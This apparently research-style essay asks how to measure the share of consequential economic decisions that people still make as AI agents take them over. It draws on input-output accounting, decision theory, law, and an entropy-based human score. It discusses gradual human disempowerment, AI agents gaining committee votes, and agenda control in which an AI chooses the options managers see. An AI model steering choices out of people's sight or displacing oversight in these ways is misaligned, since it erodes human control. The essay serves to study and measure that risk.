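# Measuring how much human judgment remains in an automated economy

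## Why measure this, and what an input-output table is

Input-output analysis is an economic method for calculating everything an economy has to produce, at every stage of supply, to deliver a finished product to a buyer. Researchers and statistical offices use it to estimate the labour and greenhouse gases behind the goods a country consumes. In principle, it could also estimate how many of the consequential decisions behind a product people still make and how many AI systems make. A consequential decision is a choice among real alternatives that materially changes what happens to people, money or physical things. People are interested in this figure because they worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as institutions stop needing human participation.

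Before a supermarket delivers a household's weekly groceries, it has set the price of the milk, decided how many cartons to order from the dairy, and chosen the van's route. A bank has decided whether to extend the dairy farmer's overdraft, and on what terms. A software company has changed the program that picks a substitute when an item runs out. Each of these choices could be made by a person or by an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its own along the way, and the household would have no way of telling which.

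Software has handled part of this work for decades. Duke Fuqua's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt* contrasts older automation, which follows fixed rules such as reordering when stock falls below a target, with AI systems that revise forecasts and decisions as new information comes in. Lokad, a supply-chain software vendor, describes an engine that turns data into purchase orders, stock transfers and price changes "with no manual touch in the daily run", but calls designing that engine "intensely human work". This is a vendor's account of its own approach, so it isn't evidence of how common such systems are. It does show that the milk order is hard to classify, because people may have thought hard months earlier about how to make such orders without anyone considering this one on the day.

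### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Many accounts of how humanity might lose control to AI involve an abrupt takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that doesn't require AI systems to coordinate an attempt to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic argument with the present, in which firms and states serve people tolerably well. They attribute this partly to people's ability to push back, since voters can remove governments and customers can take their money elsewhere. They put as much weight on the less visible fact that firms and states depend on people. A firm needs staff who can do the work, and a state needs citizens with incomes to tax, so both have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content, whatever their leaders value.

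Competition then erodes the dependence. Once an AI system does a job better or more cheaply than a person, managers come under pressure to hand the job over, even when the job is making decisions. *Position*, the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, predicts that decision-makers who resist this pressure will eventually be replaced by those who don't. For example, a supermarket that keeps its human buyers on principle still has to match the prices of a rival that replaced its buyers with AI.

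People lose influence as they are needed less. *Position* gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. A firm with hardly any staff doesn't have to fear a strike, and households that have lost their wages have less spending to withhold. The loss of influence also spreads from one area to another, because companies that profit from replacing people have a motive and growing means to press for laws and attitudes that favour replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose influence that they can't in practice regain.

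This argument is about incentives, and it rests mostly on the claim that people lose influence once they are no longer needed. In a follow-up post, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors lists critics' replies. People might keep pace as owners, much as an investor in an index fund keeps pace with the market without picking stocks. Or total wealth might grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. The co-author answers that property rights probably won't hold by default, and that many existing models assume they will. The co-author also warns that readers who think the argument is only about competition may conclude that curbing competition would solve the problem.

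The reply about ownership could be right even if people made very few economic decisions, because the reply is only that they would not lose out as a result. So the two camps could agree on a measurement of who decides and still disagree about how alarming it is.

### Why a count inside one firm is not enough

Kulveit and colleagues ask for three economic measures in particular: AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

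Economists have begun to measure AI's share of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the "AI GDP" of the United States was about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of the economy. But this number could mislead badly as a guide to who makes decisions. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), the working paper behind the estimate, finds that spending on AI computing grew by a little over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year, so a dollar buys far more AI work each year. An agent that resets ten thousand grocery prices overnight may add almost nothing to GDP, and AI could take over most pricing in a country while its share of the economy stayed small.

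The official tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP, have no product category for AI alone, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The tables separate three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but group all engineering services together. The researchers say that changing what the government collects would take many years.

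The fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes is much closer to what the argument is about, but it depends on which company's decisions are counted. Suppose a supermarket makes 100 consequential decisions a week. Its staff make 60 and an AI agent that plans van routes makes the other 40, so the human share is 60%. The supermarket then hires a delivery company, whose own AI agent plans the same routes. The supermarket's staff now make all 60 of its remaining decisions, so its human share rises to 100%, even though AI still plans every route.

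Adding up the counts of all firms would correct the national total, as long as the delivery company is in the same country and is included in the survey. It still wouldn't show which products, or whose purchases, depend on the automated routes. Carbon accounting has the same difficulty. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel instead will report lower domestic emissions, even if its residents use as much steel as before. Carbon accountants deal with this by tracing emissions through the chain of purchases.

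### What the table contains

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. BEA's *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) describes it as "who sells what to whom". Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in Economics, developed the method for analyzing these tables. BEA gives the example of a baker, who relies directly on a miller for flour and indirectly on the farmer who grows the miller's wheat. The table below extends that example to a tiny economy that also has a software industry. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

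| Seller | Sold to farms | Sold to mills | Sold to bakeries | Sold to software firms | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Mills | 5 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Bakeries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Software firms | 5 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 40 |

Each row shows where an industry's output goes. Mills sell $5 million of animal feed to farms and $45 million of flour to bakeries. These are intermediate purchases because the buyers use them up in making something else. The remaining $30 million goes to final demand, which covers consumption, investment, government use and exports. Flour that a household buys for its kitchen counts as final demand, even though it is the same product the bakeries buy.

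Each column shows what an industry buys. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) divides the column by the industry's output and compares the result to a recipe. A dollar's worth of bread takes 37.5 cents of flour and 10 cents of software. The $63 million that the bakeries don't spend on inputs is their value added, which covers wages, taxes and profits. Value added across the four industries and final demand both total $210 million, which is the GDP of this small economy.

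The recipes can also be used to count the software bought further up the supply chain. Bakeries buy 10 cents of software for each dollar of bread, but the mills also needed software to make the flour (another 3.75 cents), and the farms needed some to grow the wheat (just under 1 cent). The software firms bought software too, and the farms bought feed from the mills, so the calculation repeats, with smaller amounts in each round. A single matrix, the Leontief inverse, adds up all the rounds, giving a total of about 17 cents. Economists say that this much software output is *embodied* in a dollar of bread, although a baker's accounts would show only 10 cents of it.

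Real tables do the same on a larger scale. According to BEA's *Guide to Interactive Industry Input-Output Accounts Tables*, the American tables come in versions with 15, 71, 138 and 402 industry groups, though most of the data at the finest level exist only for years ending in 2 or 7. Even the version with 402 groups averages different businesses together. A bakery that plans production by hand is in the same column as one that leaves the planning to an agent, so the table treats all bread purchases as if they came from an average of the two.

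### From carbon and labour to decisions

The table records only amounts of money. To trace anything else, a researcher needs one more row that gives the amount of that thing per dollar of each industry's output. As a simple example, BEA (2012) mentions that water transportation was the most energy-intensive American industry in 2010.

Carbon is the best-known case. *Under the hood of a carbon footprint calculator* (2025) explains that the input-output method starts with all measured emissions, assigns them to industries, and then passes them along the chain of purchases to the final buyer. This avoids tracing the emissions of a cotton shirt back through the cotton, the lorry that carried it and the lorry's fuel, with no obvious place to stop. Eurostat (2025), the European Union's statistical office, applies the method using tables that link industries across countries, so that emissions abroad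 count towards the products Europeans buy. Cyprus Mail's *Imported carbon drives Cyprus to top of EU emissions ranking* (2026) reports that, on this basis, the EU's footprint was 9.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person in 2023, down from 10.0 the year before, while Cyprus's was 14.8 tonnes.

Labour can be traced in the same way, using hours or jobs instead of tonnes. OECD's *Trade in employment* estimates how many of a country's jobs depend on final demand in other countries. *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy* (Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour, 2024) traces working hours through world trade from 1995 to 2021. It finds that in 2021 the richer economies of the global North took in 826 billion more hours of embodied labour from the global South than they supplied in return. At 2,000 hours per person a year, that is the work of about 400 million people. *Author Correction*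 (Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour, 2026), issued in September, concerns the results in euros, not those in hours.

*The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, a 1986 book by Leontief and Duchin, used input-output analysis to study how computers would affect employment, with close attention to manufacturing, office work, education and health care. Employment is a separate question from who makes the decisions, since a firm can keep all its staff and still let software choose.

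Researchers have also applied the method to things that don't physically flow down a supply chain. *The Inequality Footprints of Nations* (Alsamawi, Murray and colleagues, 2014) combined it with employment and income data for 187 countries. It found that most developed countries in 2010 had an inequality footprint higher than the inequality within their own borders, because they bought imports from more unequal economies. This is an encouraging precedent for tracing decisions, up to a point. Inequality can't be physically measured as goods leave a factory, so its footprint depends heavily on what researchers choose to attach to each industry, and the same would be true of human judgment.

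Nobody appears to have published an account of embodied decisions, whether for a country, an industry or a single product. Some recent work comes close. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) tracks the shift of economic activity towards software agents and robots, but uses figures on investment, adoption, robots and energy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in conversations between individual users and AI assistants, and reports cases where an assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and the user seemed to follow them word for word. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, aims to gather indicators for the economy, culture and society.

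There is no agreed measure even for the simpler question of who makes decisions within one organisation. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose some of their own, based on which groups have the power to settle an outcome. The co-author who wrote the follow-up post on gradual disempowerment calls the search for indicators "the project I most wish I could personally do".

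The gap may exist partly because carbon and labour already had standard units, tonnes and hours, long before anyone attached them to an input-output table. Two statisticians counting the hours worked in a bakery should get roughly the same answer, but if they tried to count the decisions made there, they might disagree about what counts as a decision.

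## Deciding what counts as a consequential decision

A bank's software may look up an applicant's address, compute a credit score, compare it with a cut-off, refuse the loan and choose the wording of the letter. Anyone measuring human decision-making has to settle which of these steps are decisions before asking who made them. The working definition requires real alternatives and a material effect, which rules out the address lookup and probably the wording of the letter, but it is less clear about the other steps. Economists and legislators have had to break decisions into parts for their own purposes, and some of their work applies here.

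### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction and judgment. The decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X, and the payoff, u(x, θ), also depends on an uncertain fact about the world, θ. Prediction supplies information about θ. Judgment is the work of finding out u, which describes how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The decision-maker uses both to pick the action with the highest expected payoff.

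Their main example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank knew which payments were honest, it would approve those and refuse the others. Because it doesn't know, it has to work out how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs $100 and refusing an honest one costs $5 in lost goodwill (the figures are invented). The bank should then refuse any payment with more than about a 4.8% chance of fraud. If it puts the lost goodwill at $20, the cut-off rises to about 16.7%. So given the same prediction of a 10% chance of fraud, the bank would refuse the payment under the lower estimate of lost goodwill and approve it under the higher one.

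This notation turns the working definition into two checks. X must contain at least two actions the decision-maker could really have taken, and their payoffs must differ materially. The notation also shows why a prediction is not yet a decision. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a scan report gives a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign, but someone still has to weigh the risk of a biopsy against the risk of doing nothing.

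In their model only people can exercise judgment, because in 2019 AI systems could not work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed environments. That assumption is out of date. A bank can now ask an AI agent to estimate the cost of annoying a customer and set the cut-off. The split still helps to locate the decision, but evidence that the payoffs were weighed no longer proves that a person weighed them.

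### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person whose name is on a decision may have had little to do with it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, but these executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

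Aghion and Tirole explain the gap by who has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The boss picks the project she prefers if she is informed, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse herself. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate effectively decides in 81% of cases, the boss decides in 10%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to go ahead with a project.

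Anything that leaves the boss less time to investigate, such as urgent deadlines or too many subordinates, lowers E. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, but a manager who has to approve 500 purchase orders a day from an AI agent is in much the same position. Rubber-stamping, or formal approval that hardly ever changes the outcome, can be sensible when the approver is busy and the adviser is better informed.

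A proposal and its approval should count as one decision, since they settle the same choice. If they counted as two, a firm could raise its number of human decisions by adding an approval button to every screen. The human score should reflect how the credit is divided between the agent and the manager.

### What the law already defines

A statistician could also borrow a definition from the laws on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This wording can cover situations that nobody thought to list, but two statisticians could easily interpret it differently. EU governments are also seeking to amend the GDPR. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that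 they agreed on their position in October 2026, ahead of talks with the other EU institutions, so the changes were still a proposal at that point.

American states have preferred to define consequential decisions by listing the areas they cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a "consequential decision" as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in any of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Decisions on prices and other terms count if they are likely to exclude someone. The law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives a start date of January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. The detailed rules were still in draft in October.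 That month, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to narrow its presumption about when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) use the term "significant decision" for providing or denying financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses' duties on automated decisions begin a year later, on the same day as Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). One exception fits the idea of a real alternative well, because it means that software turning down a tenant solely because no flat is vacant doesn't count as a significant decision.

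California's and Colorado's definitions differ on some ordinary cases. California's includes assigning work to employees, while Colorado's excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially affect something like pay or selection. Colorado also exempts fraud prevention, so the card payment, economists' standard example of a decision, would probably not count as consequential there.

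Both states also tie their rules to how much the technology contributed, which confuses what was decided with who decided it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software whose score was a key factor in a person's decision. The final version covers software only if it replaces human decision-making or a business uses its output without human involvement. It therefore no longer covers a loan officer who relied on a credit score, though the loan is the same. A measurer can borrow the states' lists of decisions but should leave the tests of human involvement for the scoring stage.

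The lists have a larger gap for this purpose, because all three laws exist to protect individuals. They don't cover a supermarket's choice of dairy, a steelmaker's investment in a furnace or a carmaker's design for a brake, unless the choice is also a decision about a particular person. If a company closes a factory and dismisses 400 people, the American lists cover the dismissals but not the decision to close the factory. The gap would be very large in an input-output table. A flour mill decides mostly about wheat, machines and the prices it charges bakeries, so a count based on these laws would include few of its decisions except those about hiring and pay. The count would also miss many of the major corporate decisions that Kulveit and colleagues want to track.

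RAD Labs (2026), a research project on gradual disempowerment, proposes sorting decisions by type of task, such as filtering, ranking or recommending, regardless of field. This would bring in procurement and investment decisions. But the project has so far published a plan and no results, and the type of task is a poor guide to the consequences, because ranking job applicants and ranking songs count as the same task despite their different stakes.

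The simplest fix is to keep the requirement that a decision have a material effect, which Colorado's law states in several places, and drop the requirement that it be about an individual.

### One decision or a million and one

Suppose a bank manager sets a rule to lend to every applicant with a credit score of at least 620 and refuse the rest, and software applies it to a million applicants. The human share of decisions is about 0.0001% if we count both the manager's choice of rule and each approval or refusal, but 100% if we count only the choice of rule.

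The count of acts depends heavily on how engineers build the software. An AI agent that needs 150 steps for a job that used to take 300 would appear to make half as many decisions. Counting rules instead of acts avoids this problem, but an agent that handles each case without a written rule would hardly appear in the figures. It is also hard to say whether a lending manual counts as one rule or four hundred.

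A better unit is the point at which a choice is still open, meaning that more than one action remains allowed after the decision-maker has applied all the standing instructions to the case. Under the manager's rule, no choice is open by the time an application arrives. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, she has already judged every situation that could arise and turned her judgments into a plan. The same test applies to people, so a clerk who compares scores with the cut-off by hand isn't making decisions either.

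Now suppose the bank starts sending the 30,000 applications closest to the cut-off to an AI agent, which reads the applicants' bank statements and can approve, refuse or ask for a guarantor. Each of those cases is an open choice. The table compares the three ways of counting for this bank and for two cases from a supermarket, using invented figures throughout.

| Case | Acts | Rules | Open choices |
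|---|---|---|---|
| A manager sets a lending rule. Software applies it to 970,000 applications, and an AI agent judges 30,000. | 1,000,001 | 1 | 30,001 |
| Buyers set reorder levels for 1,000 products. Software places 100,000 orders, and in 2,000 of them an AI agent chooses a new supplier because the usual one has run out. | 101,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A coding agent takes 300 steps to change how the website picks substitutes for missing groceries, and chooses to release the change in every store at once. A developer approves it. | 301 | 1 | 2 |

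In the stock example, most of the 100,000 orders involve no open choice. Even if the software predicts demand afresh every night, there is nothing left to decide as long as a formula turns that prediction into an order quantity. Choosing a new supplier does involve an open choice, because the best firm on price may not be the best on quality or reliability, and nobody has said which matters most.

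The coding agent makes choices constantly as it works, but most of them, such as what to name a variable, affect no one. The two exceptions are the new rule for substitutes, which may affect thousands of shoppers a week, and the decision to skip a trial in a single store. Colorado's law similarly treats a "material update" to decision-making software as an event separate from the decisions the software later influences, and it excludes bug fixes that don't materially affect the output. The example also shows that rules don't always come from people, since the agent wrote the rule for substitutes.

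The weak point of this unit is the word "open". A firm could instruct its agent to maximise profit and then argue that the instruction settles every case, so the agent never decides anything. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) suggest a way to resist this argument in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where they say that people exercise judgment when nobody can write the objective down as code. In practice, a tester could give two people the instructions and the case file, including any score or forecast, and ask each of them what to do. If they nearly always agree, the instructions had settled the case. Two people given a cut-off of 620 would agree, but they would often disagree about how to maximise profit. The test costs money, so it would have to run on samples, and someone would have to choose how much agreement is enough.

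It also leaves the credit score unexamined. Whoever chose and trained the scoring model helped determine who falls below 620. The lending rule is still one decision, but the manager shares it with others, and the human score has to reflect that.

### Why decisions need weights

Counting open choices still gives the lending rule the same importance as one borderline application. The manager's rule was one decision out of 30,001, but it settled 970,000 loans. Decision weights correct for this. Each loan's stakes should count once, at the choice that settled it, so if all the loans are alike, the rule weighs 970,000 times as much as one borderline case. The weight belongs to the year the bank uses the rule, because an input-output table covers a single year. How much credit the manager keeps for a rule she wrote long ago is a separate question.

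Money is the easiest measure to weight decisions by. Firms already record the value of loans, orders and contracts, and dollar amounts can be added up across firms. But the amount at stake in a decision is the difference between the payoffs of the options, which ledgers don't record and which can be very different from the amount spent. A supermarket choosing between two almost identical lorries at $80,000 each has perhaps a few hundred dollars at stake. Recorded amounts also grow along a supply chain, because the price of bread includes the price of flour, so a bakery's decisions get more weight than a farm's. And weighting by money gives a small advertising campaign more importance than an insurer's refusal to pay for a cheap but vital operation.

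Weighting decisions by the number of people they affect would correct that last problem, and it comes closer to what worries people about disempowerment. But a supermarket that adds one cent to the price of milk may affect two million customers, while a judge who sends someone to prison mainly affects that person and their family. A headcount therefore also needs a measure of how much each person gains or loses, which brings back the difficulty of comparing unlike outcomes.

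Reversibility matters because people can correct a bad decision only if they can still undo it. An applicant can appeal a refused loan, but an orchard that has been cut down takes years to regrow. The worry about permanent disempowerment is another reason to give irreversible decisions more weight. However, reversibility has no natural unit, so it would be hard to defend multiplying an irreversible decision's weight by any particular number, such as two or ten.

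No published scheme appears to weight decisions by headcount or reversibility for an account of this kind. The nearest precedent, Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), sorts work into bands by risk. It recommends full autonomy for AI in low-risk work such as data entry, human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and a human final decision for high risks such as surgical robots. Bands are easier to agree on than exact numbers, but these describe who ought to decide, and a decision's weight has to stay the same whoever decides. People may well start to call a decision routine once software handles it, and if its weight then fell, the account would overstate the human share.

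For calculations across supply chains, the most workable unit is the open choice with a material effect, weighted by the money at stake. Dividing an industry's total weight by its output then gives its decision intensity, with both amounts in the same currency as the input-output table. The amounts that firms record can serve as a first estimate, and a sample of decisions can show how far those amounts differ from the real stakes. A second account could weight decisions by the number of people affected. Irreversible decisions are better listed separately than given an arbitrary multiplier. For example, a supermarket's choice to drop a dairy would enter the main account at the value of the milk contract and the second at the number of people whose livelihoods it affects. It would go on the list of irreversible decisions only if the farmer had to sell the herd.

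## Scoring how much of a decision was human

Suppose the bank's AI agent no longer decides the 30,000 borderline loan applications alone. It now recommends approving or refusing each loan, and a loan officer makes the final choice. Labeling each decision either "human" or "AI" can't show how much the officer contributed. If the bank labels every decision "human" because an officer signed it, it can't distinguish an officer who reads each file from one who clicks "accept" all day. If it labels every decision "AI" because the agent proposed the answer, it gives no credit to an officer who often overrules the agent. The same work gets a human share of 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

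A human score between 0 and 1 avoids this problem, if someone can estimate it. Firms already keep some records that might help, such as whether a person took part, how long they took and how often they overruled the AI.

### Records that firms already keep

The easiest check is whether a person took part at all, and at some firms this is enough to determine the score. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", so reviews of its code would score 0.

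Where people do take part, their presence can hide a large change in what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at another software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. It was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

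The human part of code review fell by about a quarter if we count every review, and by nearly half if we count only reviews with a comment. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

A silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is consistent with careful review, although He and colleagues warn that this figure misses many defects. They also studied only one company, which had embraced AI and didn't limit spending on the tools.

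Time spent is useful mainly as an upper limit on how much judgment a person could have exercised. If the bank employs one officer for 2,000 hours a year to judge 30,000 applications, she can spend at most four minutes on each, on average. A doctor at a health insurer who signs fifty refusals in a minute can't have read the patients' files. But a long recorded time proves little, because it can include time the work spent waiting in a queue. At the software company, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others from first human review to completion, but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

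The override rate, or how often people depart from the AI's proposal, comes closer to measuring influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about how AI could erode human agency, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking it over time, along with how long people have to decide. The trend can mislead, however. The share of code changes that the software company never adopted rose from 9% to 15%. Anyone who read this as an override rate would conclude that people were tightening their control, in the same period in which the share of changes they commented on fell by almost half. (Some authors may also have dropped their own changes.)

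In an extreme case, a loan officer who always did the opposite of what the agent recommended would have an override rate of 100%. Yet anyone who saw the recommendation could predict her decision with certainty, so the agent would in effect be deciding every loan.

### Measuring what the AI leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a measure on this idea of predictability. Their main example is a weapon system that identifies targets while a human operator has the final word on whether to fire. The measure applies equally well to a loan officer with an AI adviser. If Y is the AI's recommendation and Z is the final outcome, then

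human score = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and Σ means summing over them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after. The score is 0 if the outcome can always be predicted from the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome, because all the uncertainty remains.

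Suppose the bank's agent recommends approving half of the applications and refusing the other half, and the officer overrules 5% of the approvals and 5% of the refusals. Before the agent reports, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Afterwards, an observer can predict the outcome with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits. The human score is therefore 0.29, nearly six times the override rate.

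With the same even split, overruling 1% of recommendations gives a score of 0.08, and overruling 10% gives 0.47. The score reaches 1 at an override rate of 50%, when the recommendation no longer helps predict the decision. Above that rate it falls, reaching 0 for an officer who always does the opposite of what is recommended.

The score also depends on how varied the recommendations are. If the agent recommends approving 95% of applications and the officer still overrules 5% in each direction, the score rises to 0.63. This makes sense because the bank now refuses only 9.5% of applicants, and the officer made half of those refusals against the agent's advice.

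Douer and Meyer assume stable conditions and enough decisions to estimate the probabilities, so their formula gives an average for a type of decision. A statistician would have to assign that average to each borderline loan. Y also has to include everything the automation supplies. If the officer asks a chatbot for a second opinion and follows it, a calculation that leaves out the chatbot will count its answer as her own judgment. This would matter at the software company, where AI tools came to review about 84% of changes.

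The formula counts only what the person adds beyond the AI. If the officer would have reached the same answer without help, the formula still credits the AI. In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer calculate that an operator who is as good as the system at recognising targets scores 40% to 60% when both are good at it, and 60% to 80% when both are poor. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the score drops below 20%, even though the operator can still overrule it every time. A firm's human score can therefore fall when it buys better software, even if its staff work as hard as before.

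### Separating judgment from noise

Random overrides can score as high as careful ones because they are also hard to predict from the AI's recommendation. The table uses invented figures to compare four ways an officer might handle 2,000 applications. The agent again recommends approving half, and it is wrong about 100 applications.

| What the officer does | Wrong recommendations overruled (of 100) | Right recommendations overruled (of 1,900) | Override rate | Human score from the formula |
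|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Reads the files | 80 | 20 | 5% | 0.29 |
| Overrules at random | 5 | 95 | 5% | 0.29 |
| Always does the opposite | 100 | 1,900 | 100% | 0 |

A reviewer who overrules recommendations at random gets the same score as one who reads the files. A firm could therefore raise its human share by telling staff to reject one recommendation in twenty without reading the files.

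Even well-meant overrides can make decisions worse. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort rectangles that stood for intact or defective factory items, aided by a red or green signal from a simulated inspection system. Some students had a hard version of the task, in which they could expect to be right about 69% of the time on their own. When these students worked with a system that was right 87% of the time, the best strategy would have given them a human score of 12%. They scored 46%, and would have sorted more accurately by always obeying the signal.

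In the other three pairings of student and system, the average scores were within 13 percentage points of the model's predictions. The students' own ratings of their contribution also correlated strongly with the predictions. A survey might therefore give a rough first estimate, at least in work where people quickly learn whether they were right, as these students did after every answer.

A better check on quality is to plant errors. The bank could alter the agent's recommendation in a small random sample of files, for example by making the agent misread an applicant's income, and record how often the officer notices. The bank would also have to record how often she overrules sound recommendations, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

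In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how much people relied on a chatbot's answers, testing 1,372 people in the laboratory and online. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, although about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender".

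Their second experiment is more evidence against using time as a score. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people worse at solving puzzles alone, but it hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without).

Payment and feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants overruled 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. They also overruled fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. The difference between how often people overruled wrong answers and right ones, which shows how well they could tell good advice from bad, was about 35 percentage points with payment and feedback and about 8 without.

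Each puzzle was worth 20 cents, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to loan officers, who have training and whose jobs may depend on their decisions. But loan officers rarely find out within seconds that they were wrong, and the puzzle-solvers did badly without that feedback.

Multiplying the score by the same gap can correct the formula's main fault, which is that it rewards officers for rejecting recommendations without reading them. In the table, the officer who reads the files overrules 80% of wrong recommendations and about 1% of right ones, a gap of 79 points. Multiplying her score of 0.29 by 0.79 gives 0.23. The officer who overrules at random has a gap of zero, so his score falls to 0. This correction is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it.

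Planted errors have limits too. The bank would have to intercept the altered cases before they harmed an applicant, and staff who knew about the test might be more alert than usual. The test also works only for questions with a clear right answer. An officer may spot every misread income and still let the agent decide how much risk the bank should take, which is the part of the decision that calls for the most judgment.

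### Who chooses the options

A loan officer decides alone, but boards and committees make many large corporate decisions. Moon and Boudreaux model these with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

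Suppose five managers run a supermarket's buying committee by majority vote. Any three of them are decisive, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people could lose this power:

- **Disenfranchisement.** The supermarket removes people from the committee. With three managers left, any two can settle a decision.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI agents get votes. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but only one consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, they can outvote the two remaining managers on everything.
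- **Agenda control.** An AI agent has no vote but chooses which options the managers see.

Agenda control is the hardest to detect because the committee doesn't change. Suppose three managers are choosing a milk supplier and rank the candidates as follows.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Local dairy | National dairy | Organic co-operative |
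| Finance | National dairy | Organic co-operative | Local dairy |
| Marketing | Organic co-operative | Local dairy | National dairy |

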